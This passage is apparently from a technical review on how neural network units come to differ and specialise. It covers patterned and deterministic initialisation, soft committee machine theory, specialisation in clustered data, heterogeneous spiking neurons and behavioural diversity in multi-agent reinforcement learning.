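Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start*, claim more than equality with random weights. They give each unit a wave. In a layer with n inputs and m units, the weight of unit i on input j is:

W[i, j] = a × sin(2πij/n + 2πi/m)

Unit 1's weights go through one full wave across the inputs, unit 2's go through two, and so on, with each wave shifted by a different amount. The constant a sets the size of the signals. With four inputs and three units, and a = 1, the weights are:

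| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Unit 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Unit 3 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The sinusoidal weights are designed so that each row adds up to zero. If a unit's random weights are mostly positive and its inputs tend to be positive too, it will be active for nearly every input and so can't distinguish between them. In one layer of an image model with random starting weights, about half of the units were active for more than 80 per cent of the inputs or for fewer than 20 per cent. With the sinusoidal weights, only 0.2 per cent were.

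The paper's theorem that every row adds up to zero is not quite right. In a layer with four inputs and six units, unit 4 has a weight of −0.87 on all four inputs, so its row does not add up to zero. Such exceptions arise only in layers with more units than inputs.

Fernández-Hernández and colleagues compared sinusoidal starting weights with each model's default random start in five models, training three of them with three different procedures, for 11 comparisons in all. The sinusoidal weights gave final accuracy 4.9 percentage points higher on average, and learning was 20.9 per cent faster by a measure that covers the whole of training. The average gain in accuracy falls to about 3.9 points without one comparison in which accuracy rose from 37.3 to 51.9 per cent. Orthogonal initialisation, a random method that makes the units' weights as unrelated as possible, was 1.7 points behind the sinusoidal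 weights on average. It beat them on BERT-mini, the only language model in the study (42.2 to 41.1 per cent), and in two of three comparisons on the image model MobileNetV3.

The training procedure may also have favoured the new method. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, though most practitioners lower it during training. Good starting weights may matter more when the rest of the training is less refined.

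A later study, Shkolnikov's *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), found similar results. It compared patterned with random weights while gradually lowering the learning rate, using 20 runs of each. On CIFAR-100, the collection behind the 14.6-point gain, weights based on cosine waves performed within half a percentage point of random ones. On seven collections of medical images, there was no significant difference. The study is not a direct replication because it used other networks and a different formula for the sine pattern.

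Shkolnikov found that networks starting from patterned weights classified heart rhythms slightly better than those starting from random weights, scoring 0.959 against 0.953 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Four different patterns, including waves and Hadamard matrices, did about equally well. But Shkolnikov had tried around 140 set-ups on the same heart recordings, so this small advantage is less convincing than the ties on new data.

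Patterned weights can also contain copies. In a layer where 14 inputs feed 512 units, Shkolnikov's method produces only 14 different patterns, so 2.7 per cent of the units start with unique incoming weights. Training still separated the copies quickly, probably because their outgoing weights differed. However, different outgoing weights were not enough to separate copies in Blumenfeld and colleagues' network for reading digits.

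### Training that repeats exactly

Even with patterned starting weights, two training runs usually produce different networks, because the order of the data and the rounding still vary. Shkolnikov removed this variation by calculating the order from the data and using only deterministic arithmetic. Separate runs then produced networks with weights identical to the last bit.

These runs had no source of chance at all, and they learned. ConstNet with deterministic arithmetic did not. Shkolnikov's units differed at the start, while ConstNet's had nothing to separate them at any point. What these networks need is a difference between units, and it makes no difference to success whether that comes from a random draw, a formula or a rounding error, provided that it can spread through the network. Neural networks are therefore evidence for the differentiation reading and against the built-in reading,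 since all the units in a layer follow the same rule. (The starting weights also decide which unit takes which job, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) points out.)

Removing chance from the order of the data may lower the score. Averaged over three ways of splitting the heart recordings, the score was 0.941 with the calculated order and 0.955 with random shuffling. This is weak evidence because the results varied so much between splits, and the order of the data affects all units equally.

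Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model, OPEN-1B, so that anyone can repeat any step and check it to the last bit. The model has 1.61 billion weights and learned from 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Its starting weights look random, but a formula calculates each one from its position and a seed, the number 42. The training used no dropout and added numbers in a fixed order on every type of machine. Rounding therefore can't separate identical units by chance, so the model relies on the differences in its starting weights.

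Making a language model repeat its answers exactly slows it down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab got a model to give bit-identical answers in 1,000 repeated runs, but the model processed about 61.5 per cent less text in the same time. Another team later reduced this loss to about 34 per cent.

OPEN-1B doesn't test patterned starting weights, because its formula imitates random draws. The largest language model that did learn from patterned starting weights, BERT-Base, has about 110 million weights, roughly a fifteenth as many as OPEN-1B. The evidence that large language models could do without random-looking starting weights therefore comes mainly from image classifiers.

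## How hidden units come to specialise: calculations and measurements

Image classifiers such as ConstNet show whether a network can learn when its units start out alike, but not what each unit has learned, because nobody knows in advance which tasks recognising a photograph involves. Physicists avoid this problem by training one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights are fixed and usually random, and the student receives only inputs and the teacher's outputs for them. A researcher who knows the teacher's weights can compare every student unit with every teacher unit. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, review how physicists have used this setting to calculate a student's error on inputs it was not trained on.

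### The soft committee machine

The standard model of specialisation is the soft committee machine, a network with one hidden layer and the output

output = (g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x_K)) / √K

K is the number of hidden units, x₁ is the weighted sum of the inputs to unit 1, and g is an S-shaped function much like tanh. Every unit has the same weight in the output, and training changes only the units' incoming weights. In the simplest case, student and teacher have the same number of units.

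The overlap of two units, which measures how similar they are, is the product of their weights on each input, averaged over all inputs. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, scale the weights so that the overlap is 1 for units with equal weights and about 0 for unrelated ones. R is a student unit's overlap with the teacher unit it resembles most, and S is its overlap with each of the other teacher units. The student has specialised if R is larger than S.

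Their formula gives these errors for a student with two hidden units. The two units have an overlap of 0 with each other in every row.

| State of the student | R | S | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the teacher | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Each unit resembles both teacher units equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.012 |
| Each unit matches one teacher unit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The student can remove about 97 per cent of its error without specialising, but it must specialise to remove the rest. The units in the middle row have unrelated weights, so they do differ, but not in the way the task requires.

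### Why learning stalls

A student network typically improves quickly, then hardly at all for a long time, then quickly again. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019), all student units overlap roughly equally with all teacher units during this plateau. The error drops sharply once each student unit begins to match a single teacher unit.

Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, trace the plateau to the fact that swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged. This creates a saddle in the loss, a point where the slope is zero but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. At the saddle, both student units have the same weights and point halfway between the two teacher units. They calculated the path of a student whose two units began with unrelated weights, each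 with a slight overlap of 0.01 with a different teacher unit. Gradient descent first made the units more alike, bringing the student close to the saddle, and then drove them apart.

The units separate slowly because two nearly identical units get nearly identical corrections. Close to the saddle, the difference between them grows roughly in proportion to its own size, so the time it takes to grow large depends on the logarithm of its starting size. With random starting weights and N inputs, the initial overlaps are about 1/√N, or 0.03 for 1,000 inputs and 0.003 for 100,000. By this estimate, the larger network spends about two thirds longer near the saddle, measured in examples per input. If the difference is exactly zero, the units never separate, which agrees with the proofs about identical units.

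The length of the plateau also depends on the teacher. Inoue and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the inverse cube of the angle between the two teacher units' weight vectors, so halving the angle makes the plateau about eight times longer. When the teacher units are nearly the same, training does little to make the student's units differ. Simulations with 1,000 inputs and random starting weights agreed with the calculation.

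A plateau is not inevitable, however. Natural gradient descent adjusts each step according to how strongly a change in the weights would affect the network's output. With small enough steps, it avoided the saddle and had almost no plateau, no matter how similar the teacher units were. But it requires a lot of computation, and the distribution of the inputs must be known or estimated.

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, propose that the same mechanism explains the stages of learning in neural networks generally. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights, such as swapping two units, that leaves the network's output the same. They trained a student network whose units started almost identical and recorded when each pair of neighbouring units moved apart by more than a set distance. The loss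 fell quickly at about those times and stayed flat in between.

This fits the calculations for the soft committee machine, but agreement in timing doesn't show that symmetry breaking explains the stages of learning in large models. Ziyin and colleagues present the general claim as a hypothesis. They also point out that training can make units alike again. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, favours solutions with identical units, and so does strong noise from training on small batches of examples. Training may therefore remove some of the differences created by random starting weights.

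### Why specialisation needs enough examples

A student with too few examples may not specialise even if it trains for an unlimited time. If training is noisy, the student keeps moving among possible weights and visits the more accurate ones more often. Specialised weights are rare because each unit has to match a particular teacher unit, whereas far more sets of weights make the units resemble all teacher units equally. Each example strengthens the bias towards accurate weights, but the student needs many examples before this bias outweighs the greater number of unspecialised weights and the units specialise.

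Biehl and colleagues calculated where the change happens when training is very noisy. The useful quantity, which I call the data level in the table below, is the number of examples per weight divided by the noise level.

| Hidden units | How specialisation begins | Data level at which the specialised state is favoured | Data level at which the unspecialised state stops being stable |
|---|---|---|---|
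| 2, S-shaped | Continuously | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5, S-shaped | Abruptly | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| K, S-shaped, for large K | Abruptly | 69.1 | 12.6 × K |
| K, ReLU, for large K | Continuously | 6.3 | 6.3 |

With two units, the gap between R and S grows smoothly from zero once the data level passes 23.7, much as a magnet gains strength when it cools below its critical temperature. With three or more, the gap jumps. The difference arises because the two-unit case has an extra symmetry. If R is smaller than S there, each student unit has matched the other teacher unit, which is just as good. With three or more units, a smaller R means that each student unit resembles every teacher unit except one, which is less useful.

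An abrupt transition can also leave the student stuck in the unspecialised state, as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. A student with 100 S-shaped units does better if it specialises once the data level reaches about 69, but its unspecialised state remains stable up to about 1,257, eighteen times as much. Biehl and colleagues regard these transitions as the counterpart of the plateaus in gradient descent, since both occur because the units are interchangeable. Their simulations with two and four hidden units and less noise showed the same change from unspecialised to specialised students.

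The last row comes from Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*. ReLU is the usual name for the rule that replaces negative sums with zero. Their formula also covers training with little noise:

examples needed per weight = 2π × noise level + 0.57

A student with a million weights needs about 6.9 million examples before its units begin to specialise at a noise level of 1, and about 570,000 without noise. Beyond that number, specialisation grows smoothly and the error falls with it, so the student cannot get stuck in an unspecialised state.

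With very noisy training, large ReLU networks need about an eleventh as much data to specialise as S-shaped ones do, probably in part because specialising reduces their error more. In both models, a large student unrelated to its teacher has an error of about a third. Without specialising, the S-shaped student can reduce this to 0.015, but the ReLU student only to 0.091.

These calculations assume a student the same size as its teacher and unstructured random inputs. Afanah and Rosenow also assume that all student units relate to the teacher in the same way, and they describe the final state of training but not how training reaches it.

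### When the starting weights prevent specialisation

The course of training can affect whether hidden units specialise. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* reported that students with S-shaped units specialised and students with ReLU units did not, although Afanah and Rosenow calculate that ReLU students should specialise given enough data. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, attribute the earlier result mainly to the starting weights. By choosing these weights carefully, they produced the opposite pattern, in which a student with ReLU units specialised and one with S-shaped units did not.

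In most of their tests, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Specialisation here means that one student unit does the whole job and the other stays idle, whereas without it both do the same job. The strongest influence was how unequal the two outgoing weights were at the start (they are adjustable here, unlike in the soft committee machine). Jarvis and colleagues explain this as a race, which they worked out for networks without the function g. For each unit, let λ be the square of its outgoing weight minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights. A unit learns at a speed set by

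√(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the relation between input and answer. If s is 1, a unit with λ = 0 has a speed of 2 and a unit with λ = 3 a speed of 3.6. Training doesn't change λ, so the faster unit keeps its advantage. If it finishes before the other has got going, no error remains for the slower unit to reduce.

Two identical student units can solve this one-unit task perfectly, so it doesn't require specialisation. Specialisation helps when the student then learns a second task. Jarvis and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects the weights that mattered most for the first task. In a specialised student, it protected the unit in use and left the other free, and the student did well on both tasks. When both units had done the same job, they were equally important, so the method either protected both, which blocked the second task, or protected neither,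 and the student forgot the first.

### Specialised units in clustered data

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) looks for specialisation in networks that learn from data instead of from a teacher network. The data fall into 25 clusters, each with its own rule. Of the 60 inputs, 25 show which cluster an example belongs to, 25 determine the answers (one for each cluster), and 10 are irrelevant. For instance, an example from cluster 7 has a value near 1 on input 7, and its answer depends only on input 32. The network has 4,096 hidden units and trains on 500,000 examples, with no explicit information that the clusters exist.

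A unit that serves only cluster 7 should have large weights on inputs 7 and 32 and small ones elsewhere. The specialisation score measures this for each cluster:

score = √(w₇² + w₃₂²) / √(sum of all the squared weights)

A unit whose squared weights add up to 1, with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 on these inputs, scores 0.92. Abedsoltan and colleagues counted a unit as specialised if its highest score over the 25 clusters was at least 0.9. They included only active units, which together account for 99.9 per cent of the total importance by a measure based on the size of the weights.

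| Type of unit | Active units | Specialised share of active units | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.005 |

GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU units multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate for the other. These units count as specialised only if both sums line up with the same cluster. To see how much specialisation could arise by chance, the researchers gave the weights random directions 5,000 times for each trained network, keeping the weights' overall size the same. No randomised unit reached a score of 0.9.

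The units therefore do specialise, but the share that specialise is a poor guide to performance. GELU networks had the highest share and more than four times the error of SwiGLU networks. ReLU networks had the lowest share but the most specialised units, about 600. In a harder version with 50 clusters whose directions overlapped, ReGLU networks had the highest share instead of GELU, at 75 per cent, and ReLU networks still had the lowest, at 22 per cent. The researchers did not remove the specialised units to test whether the network failed without them.

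Their evidence that specialisation helps comes from a comparison with the recursive feature machine, a method that finds one set of important input directions and uses it for all the data. This method did about as well as the neural networks when the data had one or two clusters, but the networks had clearly lower errors with 10 or 50. A theorem supports this for data in which the cluster of each example is unmistakable. As the number of clusters K grows, a neural network's error shrinks to zero if the number of training examples grows in proportion to K⁷. No fixed power of K is enough for the recursive feature machine, even if it receives the best possible set of directions.

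The proof constructs a network whose units each serve one cluster. It concerns the best-fitting network of a limited size and doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network. It also compares two methods of learning, not the same network with and without specialisation. The proof gives some support to the best-result reading for tasks made up of many unrelated parts.

### Which unit takes which job

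Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved how specialisation begins when ReLU units start with small random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. Their model has unlimited training data, and the same curved rule applies to a different input in each cluster.

1. At first the network's output is almost zero, so the units hardly affect one another and each develops as if it were alone.
2. A unit's outgoing weight becomes positive or negative, depending on whether the unit's signal happens to rise or fall with the correct answers.
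3. Its incoming weights then turn in whichever direction strengthens that relation. The only stable end points are directions that serve a single cluster. A unit can be balanced between several clusters, but like a ball on a ridge it rolls off at the slightest push.

A unit with random starting weights therefore goes to a single cluster with probability 1. Only the direction of those weights determines which cluster, and every cluster is equally likely. With K clusters and m units, the chance that some cluster gets no units is at most K × e^(−m/K), which is below 1 per cent for 25 clusters and 200 units. If all 200 units started with the same random direction, they would go to the same cluster. The proof covers only the early part of training, which may be why many units in the trained networks were not specialised.

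The data thus determine what the jobs are, while the random starting weights determine which unit does each one. Training again from new random weights will usually assign the same jobs to different units. Anyone who wants to combine two trained networks by averaging their weights therefore first has to find out which units correspond. If unit 1 responds to large flats in one network and to remote flats in the other, the averaged unit does neither job well.

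*Beyond Structural Symmetries* calls units identifiable if the same unit does the same job in every run, and examines which built-in differences make them so. One such difference is blocking each unit from certain inputs. Suppose the second input is always a tenth of the first. A unit without access to the first input can still do a job that depends on it by using the second, but needs a weight ten times as large. Since training tends to favour small weights, the job will usually go to a unit with access to the first input. If the two inputs are always equal, however, both units need the same weight, and chance again decides which one does the job. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* therefore concludes that units can differ in design and still be interchangeable on the data the network receives.

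## Training networks built from unlike neurons

In the networks considered so far, all the units in a layer follow the same rule. Some researchers have instead given the units in a layer different rules. In most of this work, the units differ in how long they retain a trace of their input. Some lose it within milliseconds, and others keep it much longer.

### Spiking neurons and their time constants

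An ordinary hidden unit produces a number that depends only on its present inputs. A spiking neuron imitates a living one more closely. Its voltage rises as input arrives and leaks away in between, and when it reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a brief pulse (a spike) and the voltage drops back. Between spikes, the voltage U follows

τ dU/dt = −(U − U₀) + I

where U₀ is the resting voltage, I is the input current and τ is the membrane time constant. If the input stops, the voltage above rest shrinks by a factor of e^(−t/τ) over a time t. After 50 milliseconds, a neuron with τ = 10 milliseconds keeps less than 1 per cent of it, one with τ = 20 keeps 8 per cent and one with τ = 100 keeps 61 per cent. The input current fades too, at a rate set by a second constant, the synaptic time constant.

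A calculation with neurons that leak but don't spike shows why a mixture might help. Suppose a brief input arrives and the output has to peak some time later. Unconnected neurons with the same time constant all produce the same fading curve at different heights, so any weighted sum of them also fades from the start. But if one neuron has τ = 40 and another has τ = 10, subtracting the fast one from the slow one gives

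e^(−t/40) − e^(−t/10)

which is zero at first and peaks after about 18.5 milliseconds.

### Tasks with and without timing

Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*, trained networks of 128 interconnected spiking neurons to classify pictures and sounds. The neurons' time constants started either equal or at random values, and training adjusted either the weights alone or both the weights and the time constants. The table gives the percentage accuracy of all four designs.

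| Starting time constants | What training adjusts | Handwritten digits | Clothing pictures | Filmed gestures | Spoken digits | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Weights | 97.4 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
| Random | Weights | 97.5 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| Equal | Weights and time constants | 96.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 56.6 |
| Random | Weights and time constants | 97.3 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 60.1 |
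| (Guessing) | | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Giving neurons different time constants did not change accuracy on handwritten digits, where timing carries almost no information, but raised it by 10 to 11 percentage points on speech, where timing carries a lot. (The paper's figure of 15–20 per cent is relative to the uniform network's accuracy.) The gain on gestures was in between, and came from distinguishing movements such as clockwise and anticlockwise circles. The clothing pictures are an exception, since they are static but accuracy still rose by about 8 points with random starting values. The random values probably prevented bad training runs, because results varied widely among the networks with equal starting values.

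The comparison is reasonably fair to the uniform network. For spoken digits, Perez-Nieves and colleagues gave it the best single time constant they found in a search, and individual time constants added only 0.23 per cent to the number of parameters. However, the best result for spoken digits came from neurons that started out alike and became different in training. They therefore did not need to differ beforehand, as long as training could change their time constants as well as their weights.

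Varied time constants also made the networks less sensitive to conditions that the researchers had not tuned them for. In a separate test, networks had to reproduce a zebra finch's call. The researchers chose the settings for networks of 1,000 neurons. At much larger sizes, the uniform network failed while the fully mixed one kept working.

After training in simulations by Perez-Nieves and colleagues, most time constants were short and a few were long, whatever their starting values. Recordings from 172 cells in the mouse cochlear nucleus, 164 in the mouse visual cortex and 236 in the human temporal lobe have a similarly lopsided distribution. Only the general shape matches, because the exact distribution depends on the task in the simulations and on the animal and brain region in the recordings. The researchers also capped the time constants at 100 milliseconds based on recorded values,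 which limited how far the simulated and recorded distributions could differ. They do not rule out that living neurons vary merely because development is noisy.

### Small networks of very unlike neurons

Golmohammadi and Tetzlaff (2024), in *Robust Computation with Intrinsic Heterogeneity*, tested whether untrained differences are enough. They gave each neuron a random time constant and random connections, and kept both fixed. They trained only the weights that combine the neurons' activity into an output, an approach called reservoir computing. The input was three chaotic signals, and each of the 465 tasks was to compute the value of one signal at an earlier or later moment, raised to a power between 1 and 5.

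A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant the network did no better than always giving the average. A network of 100 very unlike neurons scored at least as well as one of 1,000 identical neurons, although it had a tenth as much training data. In a 2026 revision with 882 tasks, a network of 50 very unlike neurons beat a uniform network ten times larger at every level of difficulty. Golmohammadi and Tetzlaff present these scores as graphs, without exact figures.

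Drawing time constants from a long-tailed distribution, in which a few neurons are very slow, improved the scores, but drawing them from normal or uniform distributions with the same mean and variance did not. Perez-Nieves and colleagues had tested something similar by making 5 per cent of otherwise identical neurons very slow. On speech at an unfamiliar speed, that network's accuracy was between those of the identical-neuron and fully mixed networks, so the few slow neurons provided only part of the benefit.

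Removing every connection between neurons did not lower the scores of the networks whose neurons differed most. Without connections, each neuron filters the signal on its own, and the output combines the results, much as a crowd's average combines independent guesses. The benefit in these tasks therefore comes from combining differently filtered versions of the same signal, and does not require the neurons to interact.

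### When connections replace slow neurons

A reservoir puts the uniform network at a disadvantage, because its connections cannot learn, and connections can make a fast neuron behave like a slow one. If a leaky neuron feeds a share w of its output back to itself, its effective time constant becomes

τ / (1 − w)

With τ = 20 milliseconds and w = 0.8, the neuron acts as if its time constant were 100 milliseconds. Loops through several neurons can have the same effect.

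Abulikemu, Suckling and Mamalakis (2026), in *Intrinsic timescale placement shapes temporal computation and learning in recurrent networks*, measured how much of the benefit remains when connections can do this. Their networks had 64 leaky units that don't spike. In the uniform networks, all units shared one learned time constant, and in the others each unit learned its own. One task was to recover two signals from noisy mixtures, and in its hardest version one signal changed 16 times as fast as the other. A score of 0 corresponds to a method without memory and 1 to a calculated reference value.

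| Connections among the units | Score of the uniform network | Advantage of unlike time constants | Spread of effective timescales in the uniform network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.257 | 0.046 |
| Random and fixed | 0.934 | 0.029 | 0.296 |
| Trained | 0.994 | 0.002 | 1.076 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the units' timescales, so 1.076 means that timescales typically differ from the middle value by a factor of about three. The uniform network thus developed its own mix of fast and slow units through training, and the advantage of learning separate time constants almost vanished. A second task, recalling an input after a delay, showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence against the built-in reading for tasks of this kind, though both tasks are simple and the networks are small.

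Built-in differences can still influence learning. In further tests with 128 units, Abulikemu and colleagues reassigned the same set of time constants among the units without changing the connections. The network performed better when the slowest time constants went to the units already most involved in its slow activity, and the benefit was generally larger when it had to remember for longer. When the connections could be trained, a good arrangement gave the network a head start in learning, and training partly made up for a bad one.

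### Different firing thresholds

Perez-Nieves and colleagues found that giving neurons different firing thresholds made no appreciable difference, because in their neuron model changing the threshold is almost equivalent to rescaling the voltage. Gast, Solla and Kennedy (2024), in *Neural heterogeneity controls computations in spiking neural networks*, used a more detailed neuron model with untrained connections and found that the spread of thresholds had large effects, which depended on the neuron type and the task.

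Excitatory neurons make the neurons they connect to more likely to fire. A network of them can have two stable states, quiet and active, and can remember a stimulus by staying active after it ends. Gast and colleagues arranged 2,000 such neurons in a ring and stimulated one section of it. When the neurons had nearly equal firing thresholds (a spread of 0.2 millivolts), that section kept firing, which preserved the stimulus's location. When the thresholds were more varied (a spread of 1.5 millivolts), the firing usually leaked into other parts of the ring and the location was lost, except after some narrow stimuli.

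But when the network had to turn a short pulse into a longer signal of a given shape, the error instead fell as the spread of thresholds grew, whether the network was initially quiet, rhythmic or continuously active. Similar neurons tend to fire together and then recover together, which leaves few of them available to shape the output. Networks with unlike thresholds also responded more consistently, whatever state they were in when the pulse arrived.

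Inhibitory neurons make others less likely to fire. When their firing thresholds were similar, they fired in step and imposed their rhythm on the excitatory neurons, which then lost their two stable states. When the thresholds varied widely, the excitatory neurons kept both states, and input to the inhibitory ones could switch the network between them. Gast and colleagues suggest that inhibitory variety controls how signals pass through a circuit, while excitatory variety controls a trade-off between remembering locations and generating signals. They trained only the output weights, so they did not test whether training the other connections could compensate for an unsuitable spread of thresholds.

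Zhang and Cui (2025), in *Neural heterogeneity as a unifying mechanism for efficient learning*, came closest to showing that a spiking network needs differences among its neurons. They connected every neuron to every other, briefly stimulated all of them, and trained the output to reproduce a wave. The network failed when its neurons were identical. Differences in background current, in strength of coupling to the network, or in how fully the voltage resets after a spike were each enough to make it work. Widening the differences further brought no significant gain, and very large differences made performance worse.

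This is close to the situation in the proofs about interchangeable units. A different background current, which is a difference in input rather than make-up, was enough to restore the network. The result therefore supports the differentiation reading more than the built-in one.

Zhang and Cui also used FORCE learning, which feeds errors back into the network as it runs. Uniform networks learned adequately with this method when the settings were carefully chosen. Differences among neurons widened the range of settings that worked, in some cases lowering the minimum workable strength of the fixed connections from 3,000 to 1,000 in the model's units. The paper's heading, "Heterogeneity is needed in the FORCE learning network", overstates this finding.

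### Learned mixtures of activation functions

Units without spikes or time constants can differ in their activation function, the rule that turns the weighted sum of a unit's inputs into its output. *Neuronal diversity can improve machine learning for physics and beyond* (Choudhary, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes networks from William Ditto's group at North Carolina State University that learn these rules themselves. A small sub-network replaces the fixed rule and takes the weighted sum as its input. In the main experiments, half the hidden units use one learned rule and half use another.

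Training has two loops. The inner loop adjusts the network's ordinary weights while the rules stay fixed. The outer loop then changes the rules slightly in the direction that would have lowered the error over the whole inner loop, and the network starts again. In one experiment, both rules began as a sine wave and became different during training.

The first task was to classify simplified digits with 100 hidden units. Averaged over 50 networks of each kind, the mixture was more accurate than networks using only the first rule, only the second, or ReLU. Rules that evolved as a pair may work badly alone, so this result would be weak evidence by itself. But in a further comparison, the mixture also beat networks with a single learned rule on average at every network size tested. It also did better on average at forecasting an oscillating circuit, the orbit of a star and the swing of a filmed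 pendulum clock. Choudhary and colleagues present the results as box plots of many runs, so the size of the gain is hard to state as one number.

They also calculated how many independent patterns of activity the hidden units produced. The measure is 1 if all the units rise and fall together, and equals the number of units if they vary independently and equally. The mixed networks had the highest averages for both this measure and accuracy. Finding the rules takes a lot of computation because every step of the outer loop requires another round of training, but the finished rules can be reused in other networks.

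### Parameter counts and large networks

Many of these studies compare networks with the same number of neurons, which is fair when the differences add few parameters. Individual time constants add one or two parameters per neuron, whereas the number of connections in a fully connected network grows with the square of the number of neurons. The comparison is less clearly fair for *HetSyn* (2025), which varies time constants among synapses, because networks have far more synapses than neurons. Its networks still judged correctly every time whether two cues 800 milliseconds apart matched when 80 per cent of the synapses were masked.

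Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Dive into the Power of Neuronal Heterogeneity*, matched the number of trainable parameters instead. They left the weights random and trained only four properties of each neuron. These networks matched or outperformed uniform ones with trained weights on simulated robot control, and retained a signal for more steps. Time constants mattered most. On one robot, training them alone gave a reward of 3,967, compared with 101 for thresholds alone and 4,221 for all four properties. But the fixed random weights don't count as trainable, so networks with equal counts can differ greatly in size. At four properties per neuron, 16,384 trainable numbers describe 4,096 neurons, while the same number of weights connects just 128 neurons to 128 others.

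A uniform network can often match the accuracy of a network of unlike neurons if it is larger. Perez-Nieves and colleagues cite a uniform network of 1,024 neurons that reached 83.2 per cent on the spoken digits, against 82.7 per cent for their 128 unlike neurons, though the larger network also used artificially expanded training data. If both were fully connected, the larger one would have 64 times as many connections within the layer. Artis and colleagues cite a similar finding that uniform spiking networks need substantially more parameters to reach the same accuracy. Their model of a production system also needed more resources when its agents were alike.

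These results support the best-result reading when the size of the network is fixed and the task depends on timing. None of them shows that a network needs built-in differences once it can train its connections and add neurons. Golmohammadi and Tetzlaff found tasks on which uniform networks won, including a decision task that suited the neurons' shared time constant. They expect that full training is almost certainly better when one task matters most and there are enough resources.

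That may be why uniform layers remain the standard choice for large models, which can specialise by training their billions of weights. These experiments used networks of at most a few thousand neurons, so they don't show whether a mixture would still help at that scale. Perez-Nieves and colleagues used about two years of GPU time, even though most of their networks had only 128 neurons. Unlike neurons look more useful in small, cheap systems that must handle many tasks with little training. Some brain-inspired chips already have them, because manufacturing makes each artificial neuron slightly different.

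## Experiments with groups of artificial agents

Unlike a single artificial neuron, a robot or a program that plays football perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such agents act in a simulated world, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. Researchers commonly run the same network in every agent, because every agent's experience then trains the same weights and learning is faster. The drawback is that the agents are exact copies, so they respond identically whenever they observe the same thing. Separate networks allow agents to respond differently but learn more slowly.

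### Football teams with a set amount of diversity

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) describe a compromise in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, DiCo, computes each agent's action from a network that all the agents share and a network of the agent's own:

action = shared part + (target diversity ÷ current diversity) × individual part

DiCo measures diversity by comparing the actions that different agents would choose in the same situation, then averaging the differences over all pairs of agents and many situations. To reach a target diversity, it scales the individual part of each agent's policy and leaves the shared part alone. If the individual parts differ by 0.4 on average and the target is 0.2, DiCo halves them. A target of 0 leaves only the shared part. Earlier methods added a reward for being different, which could distract agents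 from the task, whereas DiCo leaves the reward unchanged.

In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), the same three researchers trained simulated football teams against opponents that followed hand-written rules and grew stronger during training. With two players a side, identical players usually both chased the ball. Players with a moderate diversity target did better. In one match, one of them dribbled into the corner and passed across to the other, who had run straight to the goal. When players could push the ball but not kick it, a diversity target of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5.

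With five a side and no kicking, teams with controlled diversity averaged about 1, compared with 0.75 for teams of identical players. One player in the diverse team became a goalkeeper, staying in its own goal and intercepting attacks, although all five players had the same body and nobody had programmed the role. But when players could kick and had separate networks with no limit on diversity, they became extremely different from one another and failed to learn the game.

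Identical players can also reach the top score, though less reliably. The best identical team of five and the best diverse team both scored in almost every match against the hand-written opponents. When these two teams played each other 10,000 times, the diverse team won 50.6 per cent of the matches. The gap may have been small, because the identical team won the other 49.4 per cent unless some matches ended without a goal.

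Giving each player its own network helped more when the players also had different bodies. Bettini and colleagues made some players big and slow and others small and fast. Players that shared a network could work out their roles only from where they stood at kick-off, and when the researchers lined them up in a random order, these players all played the same way. Players with their own networks kept their roles.

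In another task, four agents start at a crossroads and look for food at the ends of four corridors, each seeing only what is nearby. Identical agents all go the same way. If each agent also receives its own number as an input, a shared network can learn to send them in different directions. The number does the same job as the unique names that let processors elect a leader. The numbered agents still learned more slowly and found less food than agents whose diversity the researchers kept above a high minimum. These experiments support the best-result reading for particular tasks and amounts of training, but do not show that a group must have differences in make-up.

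### Rewards that favour unlike agents

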